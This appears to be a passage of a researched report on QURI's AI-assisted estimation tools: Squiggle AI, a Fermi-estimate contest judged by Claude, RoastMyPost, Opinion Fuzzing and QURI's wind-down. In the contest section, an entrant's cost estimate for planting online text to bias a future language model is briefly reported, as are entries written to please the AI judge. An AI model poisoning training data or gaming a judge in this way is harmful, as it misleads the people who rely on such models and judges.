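Using different language models helps somewhat more. In one task, Brenne and Meske asked three models to estimate the cost of rebuilding New York's subway from scratch, for which the reference answer was $450 billion. The median estimates were $900 billion from GPT-5, $1.05 trillion from Gemini 2.5 Pro and $278 billion from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the models erred in different directions, pooling their answers cut the average error from 110% to 72%. The average of Claude's answers was off by 41%, but nobody could have known beforehand which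 model to pick. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found that mixing models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of a single model, but that no mixture beat the best single model.

Comparing several versions is more useful than averaging their results, because averaging hides differences in their assumptions. If one Slack program allows for a team that never searches its old messages and another doesn't, the user has found an assumption to settle, perhaps by asking the team.

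## QURI's wider work on AI-assisted estimation, and where it stopped

QURI built Squiggle AI partly as an experiment in how well language models reason. In the launch announcement, Gooen wrote that automated cost-effectiveness analysis could become one foundation for better reasoning by language models in general. Developers had put far more work into narrow tasks such as coding than into broad decisions about where to spend money or effort, but Gooen thought those were tractable too.

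The idea predates Squiggle AI. In *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics* (2024), Gooen described systems that combine a language model with software for collecting data, modelling the world, drawing out people's judgments, forecasting and presenting the results. Squiggle AI does the modelling and some of the presentation.

QURI was less sure how much of this work to do in advance. In its October 2024 essay, QURI proposed a library of 100 to 1,000 shared estimation functions for language models to use, such as one for the emissions of a flight. Elsewhere, Gooen saw little benefit in saving an estimation model that a language model could easily write again. He thought it would be more useful to save hints that were hard to work out, such as which considerations matter most when estimating OpenAI's revenue.

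### What a formal model has to beat

Most of the October essay is about how to tell whether a generated model is good. The baseline is a language model's direct prose answer, and QURI had only crude rules of thumb for predicting when a generated model would beat that answer by enough to justify the extra cost. For example, looking up the height of the Eiffel Tower is better than modelling it.

QURI called accuracy arguably the most important quality of a model, and it is also the easiest to measure. If the answer to a question is known, a tester can compare it with the program's estimate. Developers could also use the scores in reinforcement learning to reward a language model for writing accurate programs. Testers can score functions the same way. For example, a function that estimates any company's market value on any date makes thousands of predictions, and a tester can check a sample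 of them. Clarity is harder to score, although QURI suggested that language models could at least grade how easy a program is to audit.

A simple test would ask both Squiggle AI and a language model used directly for 90% intervals on the same questions, then compare the results with the known answers. QURI had no such results when it launched the tool. Even if Squiggle AI scored well, it would be unclear how well that accuracy carried over to questions without clear answers, as QURI acknowledged in the essay. For example, a tool could estimate company revenues well but misjudge how many QALYs a restored cathedral is worth.

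Some questions have answers that arrive too late to help. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes a trial of an AI forecaster from FutureSearch, a company whose tools Gooen had suggested for estimating individual distributions. After five minutes of research, the forecaster put a 7% chance on the US rate of respiratory infections halving by 2040, a forecast nobody can fully score until then.

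QURI also suggested a way to judge accuracy without known answers. Suppose an intuitive guess has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, while an estimation model gives a mean of 46 and a standard deviation of 15. If the model is well calibrated, its narrower result is probably more accurate, and a system could use such comparisons to choose between generated models. But language models tend to be overconfident, so this rule could select the most overconfident estimation model. If the true standard deviation were still 30, the model's 90% interval, roughly 21 to 71, would contain the right answer only 59% of the time.

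### A contest with a machine judge

In February 2025, QURI offered $300 for the most interesting Fermi estimate and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score the entries. Gooen published the full judging prompts beforehand. Claude rated each entry from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and QURI averaged three runs for each. Surprise counted for 40% of the total, while relevance to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, robustness and model quality counted for 20% each.

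Eight entries from seven people reached the final table in *Fermi Model Competition Evaluation Results* (2025). The winner, dmartin89, estimated that climate migration would produce nearly 300,000 extra patents worth about $148 billion over 30 years. The runner-up was kairos_. Their totals follow from the published scores:

- dmartin89: 0.4 × 7.67 + 0.2 × (7.50 + 7.17 + 8.8) = 7.76, which rounds to 7.8
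- kairos_: 0.4 × 7.0 + 0.2 × (9.0 + 7.0 + 8.0) = 7.6

QURI originally announced kairos_ as the winner. Because it had published the scores and the judge's comments, a participant who examined the scoring app was able to find an error in its calculations that QURI had missed. When QURI redid the calculations, dmartin89's surprise score rose sharply and the result changed. Gooen personally paid for an extra $100 second prize for kairos_.

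The corrected result was still close. In its three runs, the judge gave dmartin89's entry surprise scores of 8, 8 and 7. If it had given 7 each time, the entry's total would have been 7.5 and kairos_ would have won. The weights also affected the result, as the last column of this table shows for the top two entries and the two that used Squiggle AI.

| Entry | Surprise | Relevance | Robustness | Quality | Total | Average without surprise |
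|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dmartin89 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| kairos_ | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| ALLFED | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| niplav | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

Without the surprise criterion, kairos_ would have won and niplav would have risen from seventh place to joint third.

William Kiely, who was considering entering, objected to this weighting while the contest was open. Kiely pointed out that an extreme result may only mean that the model is wrong, and the rules didn't say whether a surprising estimate also had to be believable. Gooen replied that a model isn't very useful if it returns the answer its reader already expected, and that a surprising but poor entry would get only a mediocre total because of the other three criteria.

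That reply is only partly convincing. An entry with 10 for surprise and 5 for everything else would have scored 7.0, higher than four of the eight actual entries. The other criteria also protect against wrong answers only if the judge can recognise them. The judge gave niplav's program 8.0 for quality, and only the winner scored higher on that criterion. Yet the prompt covered logical consistency, and the program's growth formula left out one of the two AI winters it was meant to include.

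The judge's comments on the winning entry have a similar weakness. It credited the entry with using World Bank and US patent office data, but *Fermi Model Competition Evaluation Results* records no attempt to check the entry's figures against those sources. In one run it called the patent valuation conservative but offered no figure for comparison. The entry's totals imply nearly $500,000 per patent. The judge did notice in every run that the result depended heavily on an assumption that 15% of migrants would move to centres of innovation. dmartin89 had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to gather and analyse the data, so the judge may have shared some of that model's blind spots.

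QURI could also deduct up to the whole score from entries that aimed to please the judge rather than inform people, but it never used this penalty. One entrant estimated that it would cost $1,000 to $100,000 to plant enough text online to bias a future language model towards entries containing a chosen phrase. That is well above the $300 prize but cheap for anyone who wanted to influence larger decisions.

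### Settling questions and checking posts

Machine judging is also useful in forecasting. Once a forecast's date arrives, someone has to decide whether the event happened, which is easy for an election result but hard for a question like whether a reform worked. Less than two weeks after announcing Squiggle AI, Gooen published *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions*, an early exploration of handing that decision to AI. Gooen's 2024 essay *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics* had already proposed using standardised language-model systems to settle subjective questions and to serve as benchmarks for other systems.

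Such a judge could help evaluate Squiggle AI by supplying answers where no public record exists, such as the number of QALYs gained by attaching caps to bottles. But a program's score would then measure its agreement with the judge, and the contest showed that a judge can miss a lot.

QURI's next tool, RoastMyPost, looks for mistakes in blog posts and research documents. Gooen released it on 17 December 2025 with the post *Announcing RoastMyPost*. Users choose among checkers for facts, arithmetic, links, spelling, faulty reasoning and forecasts. The fact checker searches with Perplexity and then evaluates the claim. The arithmetic checker first tries to verify a calculation with ordinary software and uses the language model if that fails. RoastMyPost can also do a basic review of a Squiggle program.

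RoastMyPost resembles Squiggle AI in that both split a large task into fixed steps with narrow instructions and use ordinary code for some of the checks. QURI tried letting the language model plan its own steps in RoastMyPost, but found this much slower and more expensive for little gain. The main difference between the tools is that Squiggle reports an error when a program can't run, while a false sentence in a blog post triggers no similar error.

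False alarms were a serious problem. One early user found that the tool had flagged a sentence as an unsupported generalisation, although most of the post supported it. The tool also flagged as wrong the claim that there are more farmed shrimp than farmed chickens. Gooen thought this error came from mixing up the number killed with the number alive at one time. The user objected that a checker isn't much help if it mostly confirms true statements, marks some of them as false and finds few real errors.

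The arithmetic supports that objection. Suppose a post contains 40 true claims and 2 false ones, and the checker wrongly flags 10% of the true claims and catches half of the false ones. The author gets five warnings, four of them wrong. *Announcing RoastMyPost* therefore recommends using the tool to flag possible problems for a person to review, not to decide what to publish. Some users found it useful in that role, including one who used it to assess research.

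### Sampling many answers

Two days later, Gooen published *Opinion Fuzzing*, a proposal that extends Squiggle AI's advice to run each question several times. It recommends varying the language model, the wording of the question and the persona the model adopts, such as an energy analyst or an investor. With 20 wordings, 5 language models and 4 personas, one question takes 400 calls. The user then looks for patterns in the answers, such as a wording that consistently raises the estimates.

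Gooen gives the hypothetical example of forecasting whether US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. A single call might return 65%. The 400 calls might return answers from 35% to 85%, with the highest based on the assumption that the government implements its climate legislation aggressively. A user who finds that assumption can investigate it, but an average alone wouldn't give them a reason to.

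At December 2025 prices, 400 short calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $2.28. With Squiggle AI, 400 full programs would have cost $40 to $140 at its launch prices, so sampling on this scale suits short answers better than whole models.

Gooen pointed to AI forecasting contests run by Metaculus as evidence that combining answers works. In late 2024, 76% of the prize winners had called a language model repeatedly and taken the median or mean. That figure means little without the same figure for the losers. An analysis of a 2025 contest is more informative, because it found that combining answers had the second-largest positive effect on performance. *Opinion Fuzzing* also acknowledges that different language models share errors, partly because of common training data. It is also unclear whether simulated personas reflect real disagreements between experts, and Gooen wanted this tested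 before personas became a core part of the method.

Gooen had started building a simpler tool that asks several language models how much they agree with a statement and how confident they are, then plots the replies. In a trial on the future of US democracy, giving the models an article changed many of their answers, but critical comments on it had little effect.

### Competition from Claude and Python

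Squiggle AI also had to compete with general assistants. The LessWrong reader who made risk plots faster with Claude expected Claude to get better at charts within months and called this a tough race for QURI. Gooen agreed that it was hard to beat Claude or ChatGPT at many things, but saw Squiggle AI as a tool for a narrow use. For elaborate custom charts, Gooen thought a general assistant that writes JavaScript made more sense. Gooen also suggested that Claude might in future call Squiggle AI when it needed an estimation model.

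Roman Leventov, the reader who argued for PyMC, proposed running it in Marimo, an interactive Python notebook that already offered free hosting, sharing and an AI assistant. The Slack estimate shows how much extra code this involves:

```
import numpy as np
import pymc as pm

with pm.Model():
    hours = pm.Lognormal("hours", mu=np.log(2), sigma=0.42)
    pm.Deterministic("slack_return", 10 * hours * 40 / (10 * 8.75))
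    draws = pm.sample_prior_predictive(1000)
```

The calculation is the same, but the writer has to convert `1 to 4` into a median and a spread, and a reader has to convert them back. A short helper function would fix that. The extra typing hardly matters when a language model writes the code, and language models have been trained on far more Python than Squiggle. Squiggle's remaining advantages are that a person can read the assumptions at a glance and that Squiggle Hub displays them beside the charts.

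Gooen was cautious about newer tools partly because of experience. People had urged QURI to adopt the programming languages Julia and OCaml, and QURI itself had been excited about ReScript before interest in it faded. Leventov pointed out that Marimo had just raised $5 million, but Gooen was almost as hesitant to rely on projects backed by venture capital as on small independent ones.

Gooen said QURI could add Python output if users wanted it, because Squiggle AI was "fairly language-independent". This is plausible for the four stages and the repair loop, which would work with any language that reports errors. The Squiggle documentation and list of common mistakes would not apply to Python, but a Python version would need much less guidance of that kind.

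### Maintenance mode

On 19 June 2026, QURI announced that it was moving into maintenance mode and would do no new software development or research. Gooen was leaving to work on AI safety at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and thought a full-time return unlikely. Gooen had felt limited by QURI's computing budget and had become more worried that powerful AI would arrive soon.

QURI had always been small. Nuño Sempere worked on research for a few years and Slava Matyuhin then worked on Squiggle's software, but for the final year the staff was mainly Gooen. Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and several individuals helped fund QURI's work. Raising money was difficult. Two larger funders, the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving, took an interest in this kind of work, but their programmes closed fairly quickly.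 Gooen said most funders in effective altruism now focused on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks.

Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will stay online. QURI is shutting down two other sites, the forecasting sites Foretold and Metaforecast, which had already stopped working. It has no full-time employees, but a couple of part-time contractors remain and Gooen is still president of the board. The organisation has enough committed funding for at least four years of servers, software upkeep, legal work and bookkeeping.

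The announcement does not mention Squiggle AI by name. The tool runs on Squiggle Hub, but someone also has to pay for a language model that its provider still offers. QURI promised security and dependency updates but did not say whether these include replacing retired language models, and its list of funded costs does not mention language-model calls. Squiggle programs that users have already saved don't need a language model.

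In the comments, a reader offered to take over QURI. Gooen replied that there was little to take over apart from Guesstimate and Squiggle, and was hesitant even about those. Asked why QURI had never turned them into a business, Gooen said the market was small and selling to companies would have drawn attention away from the researchers QURI wanted to help. Gooen also doubted that Squiggle now offered enough to support a large company, because increasingly powerful language models were "changing the trade-offs around decision tools".
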